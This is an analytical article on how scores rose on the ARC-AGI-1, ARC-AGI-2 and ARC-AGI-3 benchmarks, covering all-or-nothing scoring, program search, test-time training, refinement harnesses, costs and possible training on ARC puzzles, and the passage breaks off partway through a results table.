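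All-or-nothing scoring can magnify the effect of a new method. When Sinha and colleagues asked for a series of additions in one reply, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps without writing out its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model based on it, could do more than 100. On a 100-step test with no partial credit, V3 would score about zero and R1 at least 50%. V3 would get no credit for the steps it can do, but the change of method produced the jump.

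### Which jumps the argument can explain

All-or-nothing scoring is most plausible as an explanation when scores stay at the floor for a long time and then rise suddenly, on a test whose answers have many parts that can fail separately. If earlier answers turn out to have been getting steadily closer to correct, the ability was growing before the score rose.

A pass mark can create a sharper jump than compounding can. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, compares this effect to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the success rate rises sharply as they approach one metre. A benchmark behaves this way if its tasks are nearly equal in difficulty and each model performs consistently. If difficulty varies widely, models pass the tasks one after another as they improve, and the total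 score rises gradually.

Compounding errors can explain a climb from 10% to 90% within weeks only if the models also improved very quickly in that time. They do not explain a stall halfway up, because with steady progress they produce a single climb. All-or-nothing scoring also cannot explain the results for telephone speech or protein structure, where scores stalled and then rose quickly even though they gave partial credit.

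For many published jumps, outside researchers could not check whether all-or-nothing scoring was the cause, because the models were private. Schaeffer and colleagues could not test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which supplied several of the examples in the 2022 survey.

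## ARC-AGI-1: slow progress from 2019 and the jump of 2024

For years, language models scored close to zero on the coloured-grid puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December of that year, an unreleased OpenAI model called o3-preview scored 87.5%. This comparison makes the jump look larger than it was, because o3-preview had trained on ARC puzzles and made 1,024 attempts at each test puzzle. Programs built specially for ARC had also scored well above zero since 2020, and their scores had stalled at an intermediate level.

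### Chollet's aim and the format of the puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version of ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. By this definition, a program that masters Go after millions of practice games has a lot of skill but has not shown much intelligence. Chollet therefore wanted a test that nobody could practise for. Every ARC puzzle has its own rule, and finding it requires only what he calls Core Knowledge, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea that objects persist.

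Here is a miniature puzzle, made up for illustration. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is black.

```
            Example 1     Example 2     Test

Input       2 0 0         0 4 0         3 0 0
            0 0 5         0 0 0         0 0 6
            0 0 0         7 0 0         8 0 0

Output      0 0 0         0 0 0         ?
            0 0 0         0 0 0
            2 0 5         7 4 0
```

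The hidden rule is that coloured cells fall to the bottom. In the test grid the 8 is already at the bottom, so the 3 lands on top of it. The correct answer has 0 0 0 in the top row, 3 0 0 in the middle and 8 0 6 at the bottom. Neither example has two coloured cells in one column, so the solver has to guess that falling cells pile up. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test grid, partly because some puzzles are slightly ambiguous, but the current rules allow two.

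Real puzzles are larger, with a median grid of 9 by 10 cells and a maximum of 30 by 30. The solver also has to work out the size of the answer grid, and a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. A 30-by-30 grid in ten colours can be filled in 10⁹⁰⁰ ways, so blind guessing is hopeless. Chollet listed the lack of partial credit among the test's weaknesses from the start.

Of the 1,000 puzzles, 400 are for training and another 400 form a public evaluation set. The remaining 200 are split evenly into two hidden sets, one private and one semi-private. The private set never leaves the competition's own machines, but testers send the semi-private set to commercial model services, which creates some risk of a leak. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%. Paid online workers average about 60% on the public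 evaluation set.

### Two curves that people often merge

| Year | Best competition entry | OpenAI model, prompted directly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 20% | GPT-3: 0% |
| 2023 | 33% | GPT-4: near 0% |
| 2024 | 55.5% | GPT-4o: 5% |

The competition entries were programs built for ARC and run on the private set. Their best score rose 13 percentage points in three years and then 22.5 in one. Converted with the logistic formula and a slope of 1, these gains are about 0.2 units a year up to 2023, a midway stall, and 0.9 units in 2024.

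ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that language models' scores rose from 0% to 5% in four years. Scores stayed near the bottom of the scale even though the models grew enormously. In this test, the model simply reads the puzzle and writes down the answer grid. ARC Prize is the competition that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched in 2024, and a non-profit foundation now runs it.

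How low the early scores were depends on which puzzles were used. *CodeIt* (Butt, Manczak and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier results on the public evaluation set, where a late version of GPT-3 solved 27 of 400 puzzles (7%) and GPT-4 got 49 of 412 test grids right (12%). *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) reports 9% for GPT-4o and 21% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, although it was not a reasoning model itself. Plotting only OpenAI's models therefore makes the period of low scores look longer and the rise that followed more abrupt.

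### Brute-force program search

In 2019, Chollet suggested treating each puzzle as a programming problem. A solver would need a small programming language for grids, with commands such as "mirror" or "fill". It would generate many candidate programs, keep those that turned every example input into the right output, and run the best ones on the test input.

The winner of the 2020 competition did roughly this, using 142 handwritten grid transformations and a brute-force search for chains of them. A single transformation that drops coloured cells would solve the miniature puzzle above. There are about 20,000 possible chains of two transformations, 2.9 million of three and 400 million of four. A faster computer can therefore search only slightly longer chains, which helps to explain why scores rose so slowly after 2020.

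A search can go further if something guides it towards likely programs. Butt and colleagues trained a small language model to write programs for ARC, but almost none of the programs solved a puzzle, so the model had hardly any successes to learn from, the same problem that had stopped the Atari agents. They solved this by relabelling the failures. If a program turned a grid into the wrong output, they kept it as a correct solution to a different puzzle with that output as its answer.

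Their model solved 59 of the 400 public puzzles. Random changes to known solutions solved 42, and programs assembled at random solved 6. So learning helped, but unguided search could achieve most of the score. In a separate check, the model solved no puzzle whose known solution was longer than 11 lines.

### Thousands of programs from GPT-4o

In June 2024, Greenblatt, in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, replaced the grid language with ordinary Python and let GPT-4o write the programs. For each puzzle, the system went through these steps:

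1. GPT-4o received the grids as images and as text, together with handwritten examples of careful reasoning, and wrote about 5,000 programs.
2. The system ran them all on the puzzle's examples and picked the 12 most promising.
3. GPT-4o saw what those 12 had actually produced and wrote about 3,000 corrected versions.
4. The programs that got every example right voted on the answer.

This method solved 50% of 100 randomly chosen public puzzles, with a standard error of 5 points. The score rose by about 3 points each time the number of programs doubled. Without the corrections in step 3, the score was 37%. Greenblatt estimates that reaching 50% by sampling alone would have taken about 100,000 programs per puzzle.

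GPT-4o's 9% and Greenblatt's 50% come from the same model on the same public set. The difference of about 40 points comes from the harness around the model and from using more than a thousand times as much computing power per puzzle as earlier ARC programs. The scores in the language-model column were thus low partly because of how people were using the models. ARC Prize reports 43% for a smaller run with 2,048 programs per puzzle.

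### Test-time training

Program search leaves the model's weights alone. Test-time training adjusts them on the examples of each new puzzle before the model answers.

Three or four examples are too few to train on directly, so Akyürek and colleagues turned each puzzle into many small exercises. If a puzzle had three examples, they hid the output of one and trained the model to predict it from the other two, then did the same with each of the others. They also rotated and flipped the grids and swapped colours, which changes how a puzzle looks but not its underlying rule. This produced up to 250 exercises per puzzle. The training changed only a small set of add-on weights, with a separate set for each puzzle. The model then answered several rotated and flipped versions of the test grid, and the system undid these changes in the answers and chose among them by vote.

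Researchers removed parts of the test-time training method one at a time to find out which ones mattered, using a model with one billion parameters and 80 public puzzles. The model solved about six times as many puzzles with the full method as it did without test-time training.

| Change to the method | Loss in puzzles solved |
| --- | --- |
| No rotations, flips or colour swaps | 55% |
| Training on single input-output pairs, not small puzzles | 38% |
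| One shared set of add-on weights for all puzzles | 24% |

The drop in score when puzzles shared weights is the most relevant result for Chollet's theory, because it shows that adapting to each puzzle separately improved scores beyond what extra practice on ARC in general could do.

On the full public set, the score of a model with eight billion parameters rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. The model had already been trained on artificial ARC-like puzzles, and the gain includes the effect of the voting. Combined with another team's neural model and program search, the method scored about 62%, slightly above the average online worker's score.

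Test-time training also produced the 2024 jump in competition scores. The ARChitects, the highest-scoring team to publish its code, used it to score 53.5%. MindsAI, which held the record of 55.5%, also used it.

### o3-preview and the o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test o3-preview, a reasoning model, in December 2024. ARC Prize ran it at two levels of computing power.

| Set | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
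| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-private, 100 puzzles | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| Semi-private, 100 puzzles | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Public, 400 puzzles | 6 | 82.8% | $167 |
| Public, 400 puzzles | 1,024 | 91.5% | $1,900 |

OpenAI never sold this model, so the costs are estimates, and ARC Prize has revised them twice. The current estimates assume $80 per million tokens, which puts the two semi-private runs at $2,680 and $456,000. The $167 in the third row looks like a mistake, since the 111 million tokens in that run would cost about $22 a puzzle at that rate. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

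The semi-private runs used almost the same number of tokens per attempt, about 56,000, so the extra money paid for more attempts rather than longer reasoning. Going from 6 to 1,024 attempts added 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points per doubling. Six attempts were enough to get most of the score, so the large number of attempts cannot be the main reason o3-preview did so much better than GPT-4o.

Training on ARC may explain more of the jump. OpenAI told ARC Prize that o3-preview had trained on 300 puzzles, 75% of the public training set. The rules allowed this, since Chollet published those puzzles for developers to use, and competition teams used them too. But ARC Prize had no version of the model without that training to test, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it helped.

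The version of o3 released in April 2025 scored much lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the semi-private set at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but they were mostly the easier ones, and ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

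OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from o3-preview. It had less computing power for answering, had not been trained directly on ARC and had extra tuning for chat. Any of these differences could explain why it scored 53% at its medium setting, 23 points below o3-preview's cheaper run. That score was still far above GPT-4o's 5% and the roughly 30% at which most other reasoning models had levelled off.

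### How sudden the rise was

The rise in language models' scores looks less like a jump if o3-preview is excluded. The later figures come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the puzzles.

| Date | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| April 2025 | o3, medium setting | 53% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% |

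With a slope of 1, these scores correspond to a gain of 3.1 units in the first eleven months and 2.1 in the next eight. The rate is just under 0.3 units a month in both periods, as expected on a single S-shaped curve. At the same pace, GPT-4 would have scored about 0.1% in March 2023, and its actual score was near zero.

One problem with this result is that the pace is more than 3 units a year, about five times what Ho and colleagues estimated for the best models in general after spring 2024. Either ARC is an unusually steep test, with a slope of about 5, or models improved at ARC much faster than at other tasks.

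Scores on the public evaluation set, where low scores are easier to tell apart, also don't fit a steady rise of 0.3 units a month. GPT-4 scored 12% and GPT-4o, a year later, scored 9%. At that rate, the score should have climbed above 80%. The two tests differed in the number of attempts and in how they counted puzzles with several test grids, but these differences are too small to explain the shortfall, so OpenAI's models did stall before they learned to reason at length.

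Scores have since leveled off near 100%. Vahdati and colleagues report 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, at $1.88 a puzzle, and more than 96% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, at $7.17.

### Brute force and the small hidden set

Between them, the entries in the 2020 competition solved 49% of the private set, counting every puzzle that at least one entry solved. The winner solved 20%. The brute-force methods of the time could therefore solve nearly half of the set, and the slow progress up to 2023 was on puzzles that at least one program could already solve.

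The 49% overstates what one program could have done, because it counts a puzzle as solved if any team guessed right, whereas a real entry has to choose which few answers to submit. But by late 2024, a large ensemble of low-compute competition programs scored 81% on the private set, according to ARC Prize. Vahdati and colleagues explain that the puzzles were vulnerable because most need only one or two steps of reasoning and some kinds of transformation recur often.

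With only 100 puzzles in the private set, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points if the puzzles are treated as a random sample. The two-point gap between MindsAI and the ARChitects could therefore easily be chance, but the rise from 33% to 55.5% is too large to be. Teams may also have tuned their programs to the private set without seeing it, since they received a score for every version they submitted. That would have inflated the later scores, though nobody has measured by how much.

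All-or-nothing scoring probably matters less on ARC-AGI-1 than on long arithmetic problems, because all the cells follow from one rule, but it still matters for large grids. On some tasks, o3-preview found the right rule but skipped a row when writing out the answer.

### Different leaderboards

A chart that runs from 33% in 2023 through 55.5% to 87.5% in 2024 combines results from two contests. Competition entries had to run offline on the organisers' machines, within fixed limits on time and computing power, and could not send the private puzzles to a commercial model. ARC Prize's public leaderboard admitted commercial models, used the semi-private set and allowed up to $10,000 in computing costs. The 87.5% result cost more than that, so only the 75.7% result counted for first place.

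Mixing scores from different evaluation sets can distort a curve as much as mixing scores from different budgets. The combined system of Akyürek and colleagues scored about 62% on the public evaluation set and 47.5% on the semi-private one, a larger drop than the competition record's gain from 2020 to 2023. o3-preview scored 7 points lower on the semi-private set than on the public one with six attempts, and 4 points lower with 1,024.

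The change from three attempts to two hardly mattered. When Greenblatt re-scored the GPT-4o results with two, they fell from 50% to 48%.

The best score on the competition's own leaderboard rose by 22.5 points in 2024. The leaderboard used the same hidden set and allowed no commercial models, so changes in measurement cannot explain that rise, though they do explain much of the apparent jump from the competition record to 87.5%.

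### Prizes and attention

Few people seriously attempted ARC for most of its history. Three earlier competitions had offered a little over $100,000 in total. In 2024 ARC Prize offered $600,000 for scoring above 85%, and more than 1,430 teams entered. One of the prize's founders had called the benchmark "fairly obscure" in a post for ARC Prize.

Greenblatt's result is the best evidence that more effort could have ended the stall sooner. He worked on the problem alone for six days, having taken it up after a colleague heard about ARC and thought language models could surely do better. But he relied mainly on GPT-4o, which had come out only the month before.

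Later results are stronger evidence because they came from very small networks and required little money. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters that starts from random weights and trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes. It solves 20% of the public evaluation set. The Tiny Recursive Model, with seven million parameters, reaches 45% by repeatedly revising its own answer. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card.

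These programs' scores are not from the private set, and the programs ran on newer hardware than researchers had in 2020. But older hardware would mainly have made them slower. This suggests that a shortage of ideas, and of people looking for them, held scores down more than a lack of computing power did.

Researchers had asked each generation of language models to solve the puzzles directly, which takes almost no work, so lack of effort is a poor explanation for why the other curve stayed low.

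### Trouble with reading grids

Another explanation is that language models could not read the puzzles properly. They usually receive a grid as a string of digits, row by row, so two cells that touch vertically may be 60 tokens apart. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the blogger anokas sorted the public puzzles by the total number of cells in their examples. Models before o3-preview did well on the smallest puzzles but struggled above about 512 cells. o3-preview's limit was perhaps 4,096. People's success rates did not depend on puzzle size.

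Larger puzzles might have harder rules, so anokas also ran an experiment, doubling every row and column in 39 puzzles that o1-mini, a small reasoning model, had solved. The rules stayed essentially the same, but o1-mini solved only eight of the enlarged puzzles. Luck can't explain a drop that big, since o1-mini had solved 39 of 57 previously solved puzzles again when it was rerun on them unchanged.

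Most public puzzles have around 1,000 cells in their examples. Once a model can handle puzzles of that size, it can suddenly attempt most of the test, and anokas argues that this threshold exaggerated o3-preview's progress. It would also explain the steep slope in the logistic calculation. Many of the puzzles are about equally hard for a language model because they are about equally long, even though their difficulty for people varies a good deal.

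Models did even worse with pictures. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o had to copy images of small ARC grids into text. The model got the size right about half the time and did not copy a single grid correctly. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) reports that models score lower when they see the grids as images than when they read them as text.

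Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, had GPT-4o describe each image in words before trying to solve the puzzle. This raised its score on Mini-ARC, a simpler variant of ARC with smaller grids, from 8% to 20%. They also examined 44 failures from runs without that step and attributed 39 of them to misread images. But o3-preview worked only with text, so better image reading cannot have caused its jump.

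Greenblatt's tests roughly show how much clearer grids helped. With 1,024 programs per puzzle, prompts with better text versions of the grids, along with other changes, raised the score from 25% to 30%. A later step, in which GPT-4o corrected its programs, added 13 points. GPT-4o reached 50% even though poor perception held its scores down.

### Chollet's explanation

Chollet argues that a language model stores a vast number of small programs absorbed from its training text. When prompted, it retrieves one and applies it. Such a model can be very good at any number of familiar tasks, but it cannot combine stored pieces into a new program when a puzzle requires one. On this view, making GPT-4 larger would never have solved ARC. Chollet suggests that o3-preview succeeded because it searched through many possible chains of thought, each a kind of program in plain English. This was a guess, since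 OpenAI had not said how the model worked.

The successful methods fit the account well because program search, test-time training and long reasoning all involve new computation on each puzzle after the model's main training has ended. Chollet had also sketched a method close to Greenblatt's in 2019, though it did not use a language model to write the programs.

Greenblatt draws a different lesson from the same result. Random Python programs would almost never solve a puzzle, so if a few thousand tries are enough, GPT-4o must get close to the rule from the examples in its prompt. Greenblatt considers this a weak form of learning, even though the model's weights are frozen. Chollet could answer that the adapting happens in the loop that runs the programs and discards the failures. The dispute is partly about what "learning" means.

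Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21% is harder to reconcile with Chollet's account, because it came from an ordinary model with no search or extra training at test time. But no ordinary model came close to 50% without such help. Greenblatt had expected larger models with the right tools to beat ARC. Scores reached 50% through extra work on each puzzle, as Chollet's theory predicts, although models could do more without it than the theory allowed.

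The scores above 90% may partly reflect training on ARC puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC puzzles were well represented in its training data, and that a model can overfit to this kind of puzzle without seeing the hidden ones. They could not tell how much this raised the score or whether it was deliberate. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that solves an ARC puzzle can apply the same rule to closely related grids.

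## ARC-AGI-2: a harder test solved within about a year

ARC Prize released a second version of its puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, three months after o3-preview scored 87.5% on the first version. In May 2025 the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3%. Nine months later Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, and in December 2026 the winner of the offline competition scored 91.25%. The period of near-zero scores was very short compared with the first version, on which OpenAI's language models had spent about four years near zero.

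### What changed in the puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format of the first version but made the rules harder. Most puzzles in the first version need one or two steps, while the newer ones often combine several rules or use a rule that depends on something else in the grid. In the earlier miniature puzzle, coloured cells fell to the bottom. A harder version might make them fall in grids with a blue border and rise in grids with a red one. Vahdati and colleagues explain that beyond two or three steps, the number of possible programs grows too fast for current search methods.

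The organisers also removed puzzles that the brute-force programs of 2020 could solve, and they tested the new ones on members of the public with no special training. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and the organisers kept it in the evaluation sets only if at least two solved it. The average person still solves only about 60% of the puzzles. The organisers also matched the difficulty of the semi-private and private sets, which have 120 puzzles each, so that scores on the two are roughly comparable.

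These changes may have made the curve steeper, because removing both the puzzles that simple search can solve and those that hardly anyone can solve narrows the range of difficulty. The effect may be small, since difficulty for people is only a rough guide to difficulty for models.

The paper that introduced the test, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), lists scores on both versions as of 14 May 2025.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
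| --- | --- | --- |
| ARChitects, 2024 competition | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3, medium setting | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| Winner of the 2020 competition | 17.0% | 1.6% |

On 120 puzzles, 3% is about four puzzles and 1.6% is about two. *ARC-AGI-2* treats scores below 5% as noise, so the test could not yet distinguish a reasoning model from a brute-force program five years older.

### The commercial models

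| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | o3, medium setting | 3.0% | |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | $1.87 |

According to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announcement, the ARC Prize Foundation verified the model's score of 84.6%. GPT-5.5 scored higher by the equivalent of half a puzzle, which is too small a difference to be meaningful, but it cost about a seventh as much.

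With a slope of 1, the rise from o3 to Gemini 3 Pro is 2.7 units in six months, and the rise from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.5 is 2.5 units in five months. Both are between 0.4 and 0.5 units a month, so the scores fit a single, fast S-shaped curve. This check is rough because it uses only three points and the first is within the noise. Deep Think was about two months ahead of that pace, but it cost 17 times as much per puzzle as Gemini 3 Pro.

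### Refinement loops

A refinement loop proposes an answer, checks it and uses the errors to produce a better one. Greenblatt's 2024 system, in which GPT-4o corrected its own programs, already contained a short loop. Chollet and colleagues call the refinement loop the central theme of 2025. Jeremy Berman's system repeatedly improved instructions written in plain English. Eric Pang's system wrote Python programs and kept a library of useful pieces to guide later ones.

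The check is imperfect because the system can test a program only on the worked examples. In the miniature puzzle, a program that moves every coloured cell straight to the bottom row gets both examples right, so the loop would not have corrected it. The program fails on the test grid, where two cells share a column and one has to land on top of the other.

Poetiq, a start-up, built a harness that runs Gemini 3 Pro in a loop. The model writes code for a puzzle, the harness runs it on the examples, and the model tries to fix any errors. ARC Prize verified that this raised the score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Because the model was the same in both runs, the 23 points came from the harness and the additional computing. The gain is about one unit on the logistic scale, or roughly two months of progress at the pace of the commercial models.

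Poetiq reported a similar gain with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 a puzzle. In December 2025, Poetiq reached 75% with GPT-5.2 for under $8 a puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Poetiq had adjusted its prompt and code to get that score, which is on the public puzzles and so does not belong on the same curve as the 54%.

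A reasoning model can run something like a loop inside its chain of thought by trying a rule, checking it against the examples and trying another if it fails. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think used 138,000. Both solved it, so much of Deep Think's reasoning was unnecessary. Chollet and colleagues expected companies to build refinement into their own systems, which would make outside harnesses less useful. GPT-5.5 later scored 85%, compared with Poetiq's 54%, at about a seventeenth of the cost.

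They also count test-time training as refinement because it revises the model's weights instead of a program. Under a definition that broad, nearly every successful method on ARC is a refinement loop, so the claim that loops drove progress in 2025 becomes hard to test. The Poetiq comparison is better evidence because it isolates the effect of one harness.

### The offline competition

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* page gives the competition's computing limit as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams, about as many as the year before. The winner, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private set, and the next two teams scored 16.53% and 12.64%. NVARC had extended the ARChitects' test-time training program from 2024 and trained it on many artificial puzzles.

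The 2026 results came out on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% target on the private set. The best score rose by 67 points in a year, or 3.5 units on the logistic scale, compared with 0.9 units in the 2024 competition on the first version of the test. A score of 91.25% on 120 puzzles has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so neither chance nor a slightly easier set can account for the rise.

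*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private set. The system runs several copies of an open-weight language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, as independent agents. Each agent writes and tests programs for a puzzle in its own workspace. A refiner then inspects the agents' solutions and revises the proposed grids.

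Much of the work went into making the model run within the permitted limits of four modest graphics cards and twelve hours. The model's 176 billion parameters would take up about 350 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, but the four cards hold 96 gigabytes in total. The model consists largely of "experts", sub-networks of which only a few process each token. Frieder removed some of the experts and stored the rest at three bits per parameter, a precision at which even the full model would need only about 66 gigabytes. The compressed model was then trained further to imitate the original. To save time, a second, smaller model predicted the next few tokens so that the large one could check them together. The twelve-hour limit allowed an average of three minutes for each of the 240 hidden puzzles.

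Frieder concludes that the score comes from many complementary choices rather than any single one. That is plausible, but the components contribute in different ways. Compression and faster text generation let the system make more attempts within the limits, which would help little if the model could not find the rules. Entrants in 2025 did not have this model, so some of the improvement came from whoever trained it.

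Offline entrants solved some puzzles with smaller programs and no new large language model. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, which uses no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, with handwritten pattern-matchers to suggest where to look. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. Combined with NVARC's 2025 program, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

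AlexNot's result also shows the limits of removing puzzles that brute force can solve. The organisers had filtered out puzzles that 2020's search programs could solve, so the 2020 winner scored only 1.6%. AlexNot's better-guided search still solved about one in eight public puzzles, very cheaply.

In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that engineering was the main obstacle to reaching 85%, but that reaching it efficiently still required new ideas and fundamental science. Four teams reached 85% within the competition's cost limit that year. If Frieder's system is typical, much of their efficiency also came from engineering.

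### Why the floor was so short

Timing probably explains most of why ARC-AGI-2 was solved so quickly. When ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019, reasoning models were five years away, and researchers had yet to apply test-time training to the puzzles. By the time ARC-AGI-2 came out, language models were already partway up the steep part of the curve on ARC-AGI-1. Under a logistic formula with a slope of 1, o3's scores of 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2 imply, as a rough estimate, that the second test was about 3.6 units harder. The best models had been gaining a little under 0.3 units a month on ARC-AGI-1. At that pace, they would have reached 53% on ARC-AGI-2 after about 13 months and 85% after about a year and a half, in late 2026.

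Even with no further speed-up, scores would have stayed near zero for months rather than years. Deep Think reached 84.6% ten months after o3's release, nearly twice as fast as this estimate. The narrower range of difficulty, which makes the slope steeper, could explain some of the difference, and so could heavier spending per puzzle.

AI labs were also now trying to score well on the test. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC scores when they released models in 2025, whereas few people had seriously attempted the first version before 2024. A company that advertises a score has a reason to train for it, either by having the model practice on similar puzzles or by improving its reasoning in general. Only the second approach would probably help much on other tests.

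Deep Think's unprompted use of ARC's colour names suggests that its score came partly from practice on ARC puzzles. Chollet and colleagues argue that hiding the test puzzles gives less protection when they closely resemble the public ones. A model trained on many public puzzles can learn the puzzle-makers' habits, such as which kinds of rule they tend to use. ARC-AGI-2 had this weakness from the start because it kept the old format and took 400 of its training puzzles from the first version.

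But familiarity with the format cannot have been enough. The ARChitects had trained their 2024 program on ARC puzzles, and it scored 56% on the first version but 2.5% on the second. Vahdati and colleagues compared seven systems on both versions and found that all seven did worse on the second, losing between 23% and 77% of their earlier score. Models that knew the format still had to get better at combining rules, or practise on puzzles as hard as the new ones, before their scores could rise.

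## ARC-AGI-3: one model, several test set-ups, very different scores

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of ARC Prize's test, came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small video games. The best language model scored about half a percent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on hidden games with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next. A chart of the best scores can therefore look very different depending on the harness.

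### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has up to seven actions: five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A language model receives the grid as text, with a short prompt telling it that it is playing a game and should try to win. The game waits for each move, so the mistimed jumps that ruined GPT-4o's attempts at Montezuma's Revenge are not a problem here.

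In the public game ls20, for example, the player carries a symbol and has to change it until it matches a target, then reach the goal before running out of energy. Some refuelling stations work only once. The player has to discover all of this by trying things.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine its rules with new ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the test's technical report, specifies that random play should not solve a level more than once in 10,000 tries. First levels can be easier than that. For example, random play solves the first level of the game ls20 about once in 355 tries.

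ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different rules. ARC Prize made them different to avoid the overlap that had weakened its earlier tests.

### Relative Human Action Efficiency

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), depends on how many levels a player finishes and how many actions that takes compared with people. If h is the human number of actions for a level and a is the player's, the level score is

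S = min(1.15, h/a)²

For a game with n levels, of which the player finishes the first k, the game score is

E = min[(1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + … + n)]

An unfinished level scores 0, and later levels count for more. The first term in the brackets stops a player from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. The final result is the average of E over all games.

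Suppose people need 10 actions for a level and a solver takes 20. The level score is (10/20)², or 25%. If the solver finishes the whole game at that rate, its game score is also 25%. In a six-level game, a solver that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%, which is higher than the score of the slower solver that finished the game.

The formula gives partial credit, but weak results still score close to zero. A model that finished only the first level of every six-level game, in twice the human number of actions, would score 1.2%. ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that scores under 1% may therefore still have completed some levels.

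Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can think for any length of time and, if its harness allows it to run code, simulate thousands of moves without lowering its score.

The two official descriptions of the scoring differ slightly, but only for levels that a solver completes in fewer actions than the human baseline. The technical report's formula allows a score of up to 1.15², or about 1.32, on such a level, while ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* limits it to 1.15.

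### What 100% means for people

The human action count for a level is the median among first-time players who finished it, so it excludes people who got stuck. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games. Players finished every level in 145 of them (42%). All ten players who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. When ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one.

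A score of 100% is therefore well above a typical person's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. The testers had about 20 minutes per game, and some might have got further with more time.

At launch, the human standard was the second-best player's number of actions. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median, which is less strict, and raised the limit on level scores from 100% to 115%. It estimates that the two changes together added about half a point to scores, too little to explain any of the large rises that followed.

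### Scores with the standard harness

The table shows successive records on the semi-private games with the standard harness.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51% |
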